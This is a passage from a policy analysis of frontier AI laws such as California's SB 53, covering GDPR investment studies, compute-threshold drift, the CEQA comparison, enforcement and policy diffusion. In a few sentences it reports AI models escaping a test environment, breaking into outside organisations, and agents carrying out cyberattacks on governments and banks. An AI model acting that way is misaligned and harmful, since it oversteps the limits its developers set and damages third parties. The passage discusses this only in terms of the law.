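Research on venture capital has a better comparison group, the United States. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) tracked deals from 2014 to 2019 and compared the change in the EU with the change in the US. After the GDPR took effect, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%. INFORMS (2021), which publishes the journal where the main study appeared, reported larger falls for companies up to three years old (30.3%) and for those that relied heavily on data (31%).

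Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) later narrowed the finding in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* by separating investors by where they were based. Deals led by American investors fell by about 21% and the amounts by 13%. Deals by EU investors fell by 13% and the amounts by 4.5%, but neither figure was statistically significant, so European investors may not have reacted at all. NBER's summary of the paper, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), put the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and noted that the pullback eased over time. A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that depend more and less on data. In the more data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by a relative 19.2%.

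The comparison with the US may exaggerate Europe's loss, because American investors who pulled out of Europe may well have put some of the money into companies at home. If each side had 100 deals a month and the GDPR moved ten of them from Europe to the US, Europe would lose 10% of its deals, but comparing its 90 deals with the US's 110 would suggest a fall of 18%. Two of the researchers on the 2025 paper received support from Data Catalyst, an outside institute, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere but not to dismiss the results.

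### The GDPR and web vendors

Market concentration is the most direct test of whether a law protects incumbents. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, video hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site connected to.

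| Change from before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of vendors, all types | −15% | Back to earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all types | +17% | Back to earlier level |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, and Google and Facebook gained the most in relative share. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because those vendors offered a better product or seemed legally safer. The study has no price data, so it does not show whether large vendors used their position to charge more.

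The rebound is harder to interpret than the drop. Use of vendors had been growing for years, so a return to the old level could still leave the market smaller than it would have been without the law. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, and none in this industry until the end of 2020. Some websites may have brought vendors back because they saw nobody was enforcing the law.

Broader studies also find that small companies suffered most. Decarolis and Firullo cite research by Frey and Presidente in which companies exposed to the GDPR lost 8% of profits and 2% of sales on average. Smaller firms bore most of this, and the largest technology companies saw no significant effect. But *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the law raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6% on average. European companies stored 26% less data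 than comparable American ones after the law, as if data had become 22% more expensive, but data is a small part of what most companies spend.

### What carries over to frontier laws

Of the findings about the GDPR, the harm to small companies applies least well to frontier AI laws. Small companies suffered under the GDPR because it applied to them. A frontier law with a revenue threshold puts its main duties on a few companies that can all afford them, while their smaller competitors have fewer duties or none. If anything, the state laws give small developers a slight advantage. The EU's rules are closer to the GDPR because a small company that trains a large enough model has to meet all the duties.

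The fall in new apps after the GDPR is also a poor guide to the effect of SB 53. The GDPR cut revenue as well as raising costs, so Δ in the entry model was large. Among surveyed German developers who relied on advertising, 38% said their revenue had fallen. SB 53 does not restrict how a developer makes money from its AI model, so Δ is close to zero unless the law delays a release.

A bank choosing an AI supplier may prefer one with a published safety framework and, in Illinois, an independent audit, just as websites kept the vendors that seemed safest. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue might then have to produce the same documents to win the contract, even though the law doesn't require it to. It would be paying the fixed cost that the threshold was meant to spare it.

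Investors could also react as they did in Europe, where they were put off partly by uncertainty about how courts would read the GDPR in 2018. Nobody yet knows how courts will read the frontier laws either. This is most likely to matter for a start-up that hopes to cross the thresholds within a few years. The size of the effect is unknown. Jia and colleagues were reluctant to apply their results even to California's privacy law, which has different rules on consent.

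The small number of frontier developers also makes effects on competition hard to measure. Johnson and colleagues compared 27,000 websites. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, all affected by the same chip shortages and product launches, so a similar study of them would probably detect only a very large effect. Failure to measure an effect on competition would therefore be weak evidence that the frontier laws had none.

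### Products that nobody builds

The strongest economic objection to early regulation concerns opportunity cost, the value of products that companies would have built without the law. Compliance budgets do not include this lost value.

The number of new apps fell by 47.2% after the GDPR, and Janßen and colleagues' results suggest that many of the missing apps would have been successful. Usage of each new group of apps, relative to the size of the market, fell by 45.3%, and the number of apps that reached 100,000 installations within a given time fell by 40%. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, higher costs would have eliminated only the weak ones, and usage would have fallen much less. Janßen and colleagues calculated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps. That figure attributes the whole fall in new apps to the GDPR and leaves out any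 value people place on privacy.

So few companies train frontier models that one abandoned project could matter more than thousands of missing apps. But a developer ready to spend $100 million or more on a training run is unlikely to give up over a few hundred thousand dollars of paperwork. The more plausible losses are useful models released late and research left undone because engineers were working on compliance. Both losses would grow quickly if legislators required developers to get approval before releasing a model.

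Supporters of regulation reply that the lack of a law also keeps some products from being built or sold, because customers may avoid a technology they do not trust. Decarolis and Firullo mention research suggesting that the GDPR attracted privacy-conscious users to compliant platforms, which benefited both. For frontier AI, such a benefit is still mostly a hope, because the state laws require disclosure but set no minimum level of safety that customers could rely on.

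Avoided accidents could be worth far more than compliance costs. If ten developers each spent $5 million a year on compliance, preventing a single $1 billion accident every twenty years would cover the cost. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to tell whether it prevents accidents.

A common standard could also reduce the competitive harm. Jia and colleagues compare privacy rules to a prisoner's dilemma. A country with lax rules may attract investment from stricter countries, so each has a reason to stay lax even if all would be better off with strict rules everywhere. This is a stronger argument for shared rules than for one state acting alone. It also assumes that governments apply the rules in the same way, but Decarolis and Firullo found that national regulators interpreted the GDPR differently.

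### Does Anthropic support regulation to handicap its rivals?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The following month David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it supervises. Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear of AI to get rules that would hurt its competitors, especially start-ups.

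The accusation has some basis. Anthropic first published a safety framework in 2023, so SB 53 required less new work from it than from a rival without one. The law also stops competitors from quietly abandoning similar commitments. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and it benefits commercially if customers and governments treat safety as important.

SB 53 is poorly suited to hurting start-ups, though, because it exempts them from its main duties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that the company had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. His account is self-interested, but the statute does contain the exemption. The large developers it covers include Google and Meta, which had far more revenue than Anthropic in 2025, so a fixed cost took a larger share of Anthropic's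 revenue than of theirs.

Anthropic's record on SB 1047 does not fit the accusation well either. In 2024 it asked legislators to weaken the bill, including the power it gave the state to act before any harm had occurred. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill. If heavy regulation reliably protected incumbents, at least some of these companies should have welcomed the heavier bill.

None of this reveals Anthropic's motives, and a company can believe in a rule that also helps it. But the savings from having written a framework early are worth at most a few million dollars a year, too little to change the outcome of competition between companies of this size. Anthropic's support for export controls on advanced chips is a better example for its critics, since those controls directly limit what Chinese developers can train. Among safety laws, the accusation would be more plausible if Anthropic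 campaigned to require every developer to get a licence before releasing a model. A long wait for approval would do more harm to a challenger trying to catch up than to a company already selling its models.

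## How a law's reach changes after it passes

SB 53's exemptions for smaller developers depend on two numbers fixed in the statute, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Training methods, company revenues, officials and judges all change, so the same text may cover very different companies and models in a few years.

### Policy, bureaucratic and coalitional drift

In a 2004 study of American social programmes, the political scientist Jacob Hacker described "policy drift", in which a law's effects change because circumstances have changed and nobody has updated the law. For example, a minimum wage that does not rise with prices buys less every year, although no legislator has voted to cut it. Opponents who lack the votes to repeal a law can often still block an update, and the law then weakens without a public fight.

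Bureaucratic drift occurs when the officials who apply a law move it away from what legislators agreed. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained in the late 1980s how this can happen. Suppose that, on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, one chamber wants 3, the other wants 6, and they compromise on 4. An agency that prefers 8 can apply the law at 6, because the stricter chamber would then have what it wanted and would not help reverse the change. The agency cannot go to 8, because both chambers would prefer 6 and could agree to overrule it. Courts have similar latitude when they interpret a statute. Legislators can limit bureaucratic drift by setting procedures in the law, including whom the agency must consult, what evidence it must consider and who can sue it.

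Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle added in 1989 that legislators change too. A later majority can cut an agency's budget, appoint a head who dislikes the law, or give the staff other work. This is coalitional drift, and protecting a law against it tends to make bureaucratic drift worse. An agency that legislators control closely will follow their wishes, but also those of whoever replaces them. An independent agency with its own income can resist a hostile majority, but it is also freer to pursue its own preferences.

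### More efficient training lets capable models escape

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take this much after t years:

C(t) = 10^26 ÷ g^t

Estimates of g vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites figures from 3 to 60. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months.

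| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (halving every 16 months) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4 years 5 months |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 years 1 month |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1 year 3 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the threefold rate, a developer two years from now could use 1.1 × 10^25 operations to build a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. The state laws would not cover that model, and it would only just exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. At the sixfold rate, it would fall below the EU's threshold too.

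The estimates differ partly because researchers have few models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a direct method, which is to find models that matched an earlier model's capability with less computation than any before them. The result depends on which test scores count as the same capability and on how well outsiders can estimate the computation used to train each model. The study had too little data to tell whether efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which matters for a law aimed at the largest.

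California's threshold was also out of date when the law passed. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) traces the 10^26 figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. Newsom signed SB 53 almost two years later. If the threefold rate held over that period, developers could by then reach the capabilities the order's drafters had in mind with about a ninth of the computation.

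Two other techniques weaken the link between training computation and capability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's capability. New York's original RAISE Act covered some distilled models, but the amendment of March 2026 removed them. Developers can also let a model use more computation on each answer, for example by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation to answer. As the paper points out, the EU Act and Biden's order counted only training computation. California's definition does the same.

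A law can also fall behind when new kinds of accident appear. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI admitted that one of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. A break-in that exposes another company's data fits none of SB 53's harm-based categories of reportable incident. It might still be reportable under the exception for models that deceive their developer, but a dispute over whether that exception applies could outlast the 15-day filing deadline.

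OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

### Larger training runs bring more models in

Companies are also spending more on training, which pushes more models above any fixed threshold. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, forecast the size of the largest training run in each future year, assumed that other models would be spread out below it much as in the past, and counted how many would exceed 10^26 operations.

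| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 | Largest computing cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

These are running totals of "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive or the best of their time. Epoch AI counted each new training run once and left out later versions built on it. SB 53 requires a new report for every "substantially modified" version, so there could be many more reports than models in the table.

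There is too little public data to check the forecast properly against 2026. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It estimated that only two of them exceeded 10^26, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26). A year later, the largest training run in Epoch AI's data was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. This was barely more than Grok 3's, although Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train frontier models was growing about fivefold a year.

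The most likely explanation is that companies have stopped publishing the information. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold the size of their models and datasets. It also found that companies released fewer notable models in 2025 than the year before, whereas Epoch AI's median scenario had assumed growth of 18% a year. That points towards the lower end of the forecast, but one year is weak evidence.

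Outsiders can't be sure which models exceed the computation threshold. When companies give no details, Epoch AI estimates computation from test scores, and in its own checks those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that it puts at 10^26 operations could easily have used 4.5 × 10^25 or 2.2 × 10^26. A regulator can ask the developer, but only if it has reason to suspect that the law covers that developer.

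Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the EU AI Act, treats the forecast as evidence that a rule meant for a few systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. Counting models overstates the growth in regulated companies, because state law puts its duties on developers, and a developer with ten covered models still writes one safety framework. If 15 companies made all 235 models, the law would still apply to only those 15, though each would have more reports to publish.

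The revenue test offers less protection over time because it counts all of a company's revenue, not only what it earns from AI. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the price of computation falls by 30% a year. After four years, the same run would cost $24 million, which a large bank or carmaker could afford for its own purposes. A company that trained such a model would become a large frontier developer, with the same duties as OpenAI. SB 1047 would have avoided this with its second condition, that training must have cost more than $100 million. As computation became cheaper, that condition would have exempted more models, including dangerous ones that were trained efficiently.

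### How one threshold becomes too narrow and too broad

Critics of SB 1047 worried that a rigid threshold would capture routine development while missing smaller models with dangerous abilities (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). A calculation shows how both can happen together, using the threefold yearly gain in efficiency and assuming that the largest training run starts at 5 × 10^26 operations and grows fivefold a year.

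After two years, the largest training run uses 1.25 × 10^28 operations. One developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and the law does not cover it, although it is as capable as a model that takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train today. Another developer's model is covered because it was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, although that is less than 2% of what the largest run uses and the model is far from the frontier.

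Whether the law should cover the second model depends on what the law is for. That model benefits from two years of better methods, so it is more capable than anything a developer could build with the same computation today. If the aim is to regulate every model that can give expert help with a weapon, the law should cover both models, and legislators should lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^25. If the aim is to regulate the most advanced models of the day, they should raise it. For example, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would be 1.25 × 10^27, more than a hundred times the lower threshold.

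There are reasonable arguments both for covering every model with a dangerous capability and for covering only those at the frontier. A model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous after a better model exists, and as more developers become able to build one, some of them are more likely to be careless. But if several companies already sell that capability, regulating the next one achieves less, and defences may have improved. Nobody yet knows what models at the frontier can do, which is another reason to focus on them.

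Over-inclusion is easier to see in models that use a lot of computation inefficiently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not rate it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

California's statute, reproduced by the California Department of Technology, directs the department to recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and to "well-resourced" developers. This suggests a higher threshold as training runs grow. Legislators knew this could leave out models behind the frontier, because they included a finding, in the text archived by AGORA, that such models may need "additional legislation" in future.

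Lowering the threshold every year also has limits. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. A compute threshold would then have to cover ordinary home computers, and no regulator could enforce it.

### The California Environmental Quality Act

During the debate over SB 53, OpenAI warned legislators that they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is the California Environmental Quality Act, which Governor Ronald Reagan signed in 1970. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) describes CEQA as an apparently simple requirement that ended up burdening the state with long legal battles.

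The California Environmental Quality Act required public bodies to study a project's effects on the environment and publish a report before going ahead. Its text referred to projects that those bodies would "carry out", which many people took to mean roads, dams and other public works. When Mono County allowed a private company to build condominiums at Mammoth Lakes without such a report, a group called Friends of Mammoth sued. In 1972, the California Supreme Court ruled that the act also covered private construction that needed a permit from a public body. Most large buildings in California need one, so the ruling extended the act to much of the state's private construction. Legislators confirmed the change in an amendment later that year.

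Later rulings set a low bar for requiring a full report. An agency must prepare one if there is a fair argument, based on substantial evidence, that a project may have a significant effect on the environment. Neighbours, unions and business rivals can sue over a missing or inadequate report, and a judge can cancel the project's approval. Even a weak case can delay construction for months. How much of California's housing shortage is due to CEQA remains disputed, but by 2025 Governor Newsom and most legislators thought the act had gone too far. On 30 June that year, he signed two laws, AB 130 and SB 131, which exempted many housing projects within cities as well as facilities such as health clinics and child-care centres.

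The reversal took more than half a century and left the basic act in place, so developers outside the exemptions still face the same reports and lawsuits.

### Does SB 53 have the same weaknesses?

OpenAI's comparison of SB 53 to CEQA has some merit, since both began as disclosure requirements and neither sounded burdensome. But SB 53 lacks most of the features that allowed CEQA to expand.

| Feature | CEQA | SB 53 |
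|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A project that "may" have a "significant" effect | More than 10^26 operations; over $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties |
| Who can sue over a breach | Neighbours, associations and many others | The attorney general; employees can sue over retaliation |
| Does the activity need official approval? | Yes, usually a permit | No |
| What a court can do | Cancel the approval and stop the project | Impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

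Private lawsuits are the most important difference between CEQA and SB 53. Under CEQA, thousands of people had a reason to test the limits of the text in court, and each success set a precedent. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance, apart from its whistleblower provisions. Someone harmed by a model could still cite a breach of SB 53 in an ordinary negligence case, and courts might then interpret the law in ways its drafters did not expect. But unlike a CEQA plaintiff, that person would first have to show harm.

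Judges also have little room to reinterpret the numerical triggers, since they cannot read 10^26 as 10^25. They have more room to decide which computation counts, because the definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention computation used to generate training data with another model. If the attorney general persuaded a court that this counts too, some models that appear to be below the threshold would be above it.

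Other terms are vaguer. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. If a court reads that phrase broadly, a developer that updates a model every month would have to publish 12 reports a year instead of one or two. An analyst for the trade group Chamber of Progress, quoted by Albergotti, called the bill "a compliance minefield without clear standards". That is a fair criticism of phrases like this one, but a broad reading would give developers more paperwork without stopping a release.

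CEQA expanded because private builders already needed permits, and the court could attach a new duty to that existing government decision. California currently makes no such decision about AI models, though that could change. In November 2026, Newsom published recommendations from an expert panel that would let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. The state would also be able to cap the use of AI to build its successors. If legislators made release depend on an official's approval and let outsiders challenge that approval, SB 53 would become much more like CEQA.

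The recommendations come 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53 and include several measures that legislators had rejected or removed. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists independent audits, whistleblower protection for contractors, and an incident-reporting deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. The companies that opposed SB 53 because they expected it to lead to stricter rules can reasonably say that they predicted this.

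They were less right about the cause, because Newsom brought the panel together after AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on governments, banks and companies, and those attacks would have led to demands for stricter rules with or without SB 53. The expansion would also be public, since legislators would have to pass a new bill and companies could lobby against it. In 1972, builders learned from a court ruling that an existing law applied to them.

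### Laws that nobody enforces

A law that only officials can enforce depends on their budget and their interest in it. California's Department of Justice warned that its existing budget would not cover an earlier version of SB 53. If a later legislature refused extra money, every duty would remain in the statute, but a developer that ignored one would be much less likely to pay a penalty. CalCompute, the law's public computing cluster, depends even more directly on later budgets, because the state won't set up the consortium to design it until legislators provide funds.

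Enforcement can also change with the person in charge. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, seeking to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. California elects its attorney general, and a successor could assign the same lawyers to other work.

The private lawsuits that helped CEQA expand also protected it from this kind of neglect. Neighbours and associations paid for their own lawyers, so no governor could weaken the act by cutting a budget. California's legislators left enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general, which reduced the risk that courts would broaden the law but increased the risk that nobody would enforce it. New York charges its new office's costs to large developers, which makes the office harder to underfund. Illinois's audits also depend less on public money, because developers hire the auditors themselves.

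A law can lose its effect even when everyone complies. The Reason Foundation commentary warns that the regular summaries of risks from internal use could become "bureaucratic sludge" if companies file them when nothing has changed and the Office of Emergency Services lacks the means to analyse them. The statute reduces this danger a little by letting a developer propose another reasonable schedule, but someone at the office still has to read the summaries.

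### Ways to keep a law up to date

| Law | Who can change its reach without a new statute | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nobody, as far as the definitions go | The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |
| RAISE Act | The office in New York's Department of Financial Services | It can write rules and consider further reporting requirements |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | It can designate individual models and amend the thresholds |

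A stronger mechanism in the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general replace the compute threshold with one based on development cost, test performance or company size, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer. Legislators removed that power two months later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal among changes made to address opponents' concerns. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its compute threshold starting in 2027.

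The Department of Technology can recommend updates to the law, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* stresses that only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consult academics, companies and open-source developers, and it must use a federal definition if one exists and suits the law's purposes. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast described procedural limits of this kind, though here they apply to an agency that has little power to misuse.

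Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, presents the yearly review as an answer to "scope creep", the growth in the number of companies covered, but it will be a slow answer. The department stopped accepting public comments in June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, lists no report so far. If legislators passed an ordinary bill in 2027, it would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. By then, at the threefold yearly rate, the computation needed for a given capability would have fallen by a factor of nine.

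A separate provision gives California a faster way to change what SB 53 requires of the companies it already covers, though not to bring in new ones. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, explains that regulators can accept compliance with a suitable federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own requirements. The Office of Emergency Services makes that choice by regulation.

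The EU gave its regulator far more discretion. The Commission can designate individual models, which lets it cover efficient ones that fall below the threshold. Maldonado notes that it can also amend the thresholds to reflect better algorithms and hardware, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block this. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, for which the European Commission's *Article 52* requires "objective, detailed and new reasons". The Commission also has technical help that California's department may struggle to match. Its research centre spent nine months working with outside experts on how to classify models, which produced six reports (European Commission, 2025).

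### The power to update is a power to expand

An official who can lower a threshold to catch efficient models can also lower it to regulate more companies. If California had kept the attorney general's power to change its threshold, the attorney general could have matched the EU's in mid-2025 without a vote by the legislature. That would have raised the number of models above the threshold on Epoch AI's list from two to 33. The newly covered developers would have included France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco, if they fell under California's jurisdiction. Epoch AI could not confidently place another 22 models on either side of the threshold, so their developers would have needed legal advice too.

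The same power would also have let an attorney general who disliked SB 53 exempt every developer without repealing the law, by raising the threshold to 10^28, above every publicly known training run. Delegating the decision therefore helps a law keep up with technology but makes its reach depend on who holds office.

New York's office has a milder form of this problem. The developers it oversees, not the state, would pay for further reporting duties, so legislators concerned about the budget have less reason to object. The office would also judge for itself whether its rules were worth the expense.

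Legislators can narrow the choice by setting a formula, such as covering any model trained with more than a tenth of the computation of the largest training run so far. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only about 11 new notable models a year would meet that test in 2030, compared with the running total of 235 above 10^26. Officials would have little discretion, so companies could not accuse them of expanding the law. But if one developer did a much larger training run, the law would stop covering most of its competitors' models, even though those models had become no safer. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, and developers increasingly keep that information secret.

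Maldonado would rather have Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and to revise the definition regularly. That would deal with both efficient and inefficient models. But a developer could not be sure whether the law applied until it had trained and tested its model. Whoever chose the tests and passing scores would also decide which companies the law covers, and those choices would involve more judgement than counting operations does.

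## How one jurisdiction's law spreads to others

A frontier AI law can affect people outside the state that passes it. Legislators elsewhere may copy its text, and developers may follow its rules everywhere because that is easier than running a separate system for each place. Both effects spread the law's benefits, costs and mistakes.

### Learning, competition, imitation and coercion

Political scientists often explain policy diffusion through four mechanisms. Officials learn when they adopt a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere. They compete when they worry about where customers and businesses will go, so a town may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if the next town allows it. They imitate when they copy a government they admire without looking closely at the results. They are coerced when a more powerful government forces or pressures them to adopt a policy.

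*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) tested all four with data on three kinds of smoking restriction in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000.

| Mechanism | Situation | Change in a city's odds of passing the restriction in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Local restrictions elsewhere cover another 10% of the state's population | +49% |
| Competition | Three nearby cities of equal size have no such restriction | −14% |
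| Imitation | The nearest bigger city already has the restriction | About three times as high |
| Coercion | The state already has a similar law | −26% |

If the state also barred local rules, the odds fell by 94%.

Each figure comes from a separate calculation. When Shipan and Volden tested the mechanisms together, the estimate for imitation fell by more than half, mainly because some of the apparent copying of a bigger neighbour was learning from cities across the state. Small cities imitated more than large ones and were more sensitive to competition.

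A weakness of the learning estimate is that Shipan and Volden had no data on whether each city's restrictions had worked. They instead measured how many people elsewhere in the state already lived under similar restrictions. They defended this measure by arguing that cities rarely repealed such laws and that public health researchers had found them effective.

Frontier AI laws are still too new for legislators elsewhere to judge them by their results. When the Illinois Senate approved SB 315 in May 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for less than five months. Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, so any state that copies the audit requirement before then will do so without evidence of how it works in practice. By mid-2026, legislators could learn only about the politics from California, where the governor had signed such a law and at least one large developer had supported it.

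Competition between states is probably weak too, because a developer cannot escape SB 53 by moving its offices to Texas. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to people in those states. A governor might still worry about the state's reputation among investors.

### When local smoking bans led to state laws

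A local law can make a similar state law more or less likely. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) describes both effects for smoking bans. In a snowball effect, local bans give state legislators an example to follow, and restaurant owners subject to a ban want their competitors in other towns to face one too. In a pressure valve effect, the people who care most about restricting smoking win in their own city and stop lobbying the state.

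To find out which effect was stronger, Shipan and Volden recorded when each of the 50 states first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and the sale of loose cigarettes, which are easier for teenagers to buy than full packs. The data ran from 1975 to 2000. For each year, they calculated the share of the state's population living in cities of more than 50,000 people that had a local version of the restriction. They then estimated how that share changed the odds of a state law, adjusting for smoking rates, tobacco production, lobbying, the state government's ideology and other influences.

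On average, local laws had no clear effect, but their effect differed widely between states, depending mainly on how professional the legislature was. Professional legislatures have higher salaries, more staff and longer sessions. The estimates for restaurants show this pattern.

| Legislators' yearly salary (2000 dollars) | Chance of a state law in a given year with no local bans | Chance when local bans cover half the population |
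|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

Shipan and Volden argue that legislators with little time and few staff treat a problem as solved once cities have dealt with it. Full-time legislators can study what the cities did, and ambitious ones can build a wider reputation by taking a popular local rule statewide. For all three restrictions combined, the pressure valve effect, in which city laws make a state law less likely, was stronger than the opposite effect in just over half of the states.

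Lobbying also affected whether local restrictions on cigarette sales led to state laws. Where health organisations were weak, extending local restrictions to another 10% of the population cut the odds of a state law by 56%. Where they were among the ten most influential lobbies, the same change raised the odds by about 16%. Shipan and Volden found no clear effect of lobbying for smoking restrictions in restaurants or government buildings.

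Laws in neighbouring states had a more consistent influence. For a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour with a restriction raised the odds of adoption by 59%. But neighbouring states resemble each other in ways that statistical adjustments may miss, so some of that 59% could reflect shared attitudes.

The smoking study suggests that states that build on other governments' laws tend to have well-paid legislators with large staffs, and California, New York and Illinois all do. But all three are also large states governed by Democrats, which could explain their interest in AI regulation just as well.

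### Companies that apply one standard everywhere

Rules can also spread without any vote. In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules shape products sold around the world. A multinational company must meet European standards to sell in Europe, and may then find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied her argument to the EU's AI Act while the Act was still a draft. They called it a de facto effect when companies change what they offer outside the EU, and a de jure effect when other governments adopt similar laws. A de facto effect is more likely under these conditions:

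- the regulated market is too large to abandon;
- its rules are stricter than those elsewhere;
- its regulators are competent;
- customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or slightly worse;
- separate versions of the product are expensive to build and maintain.

A company may have to split a product into two versions early in development and then maintain both for years. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected companies to apply some of the high-risk rules worldwide, for example in medical devices. They thought developers of foundation models might do the same so that products built on their models would meet EU requirements from the start.

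A de facto effect can also encourage governments to copy the law. Companies that already follow a rule have less reason to oppose its adoption, because complying would cost them little extra. Governments may also copy the EU because they trust the quality of its rules, because the EU promotes those rules in international bodies, or because a trade agreement rewards governments for adopting them. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to borrow more from the AI Act than the United States would. They also suggested that California's AI rules might influence federal ones through a "California Effect", a term political scientists had used since the 1990s for the spread of the state's strict car-emission standards.

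Companies spread the parts of a frontier law that they cannot confine to one place. Anyone can read a published safety framework, and tests before release usually cover the one model that a developer sells everywhere. But a developer could send an incident report to a state office in California without sending one to Ohio. If the EU ordered a developer to withdraw a model, the developer could block European users and keep selling elsewhere.

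OpenAI provides the clearest example so far. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, the company released a Frontier Governance Framework that, according to Mondaq, was designed to align with all three states' requirements. The framework is good evidence that OpenAI wanted a single standard, but weaker evidence that the laws changed how the company treats its models, since it had already published a safety framework in 2023.

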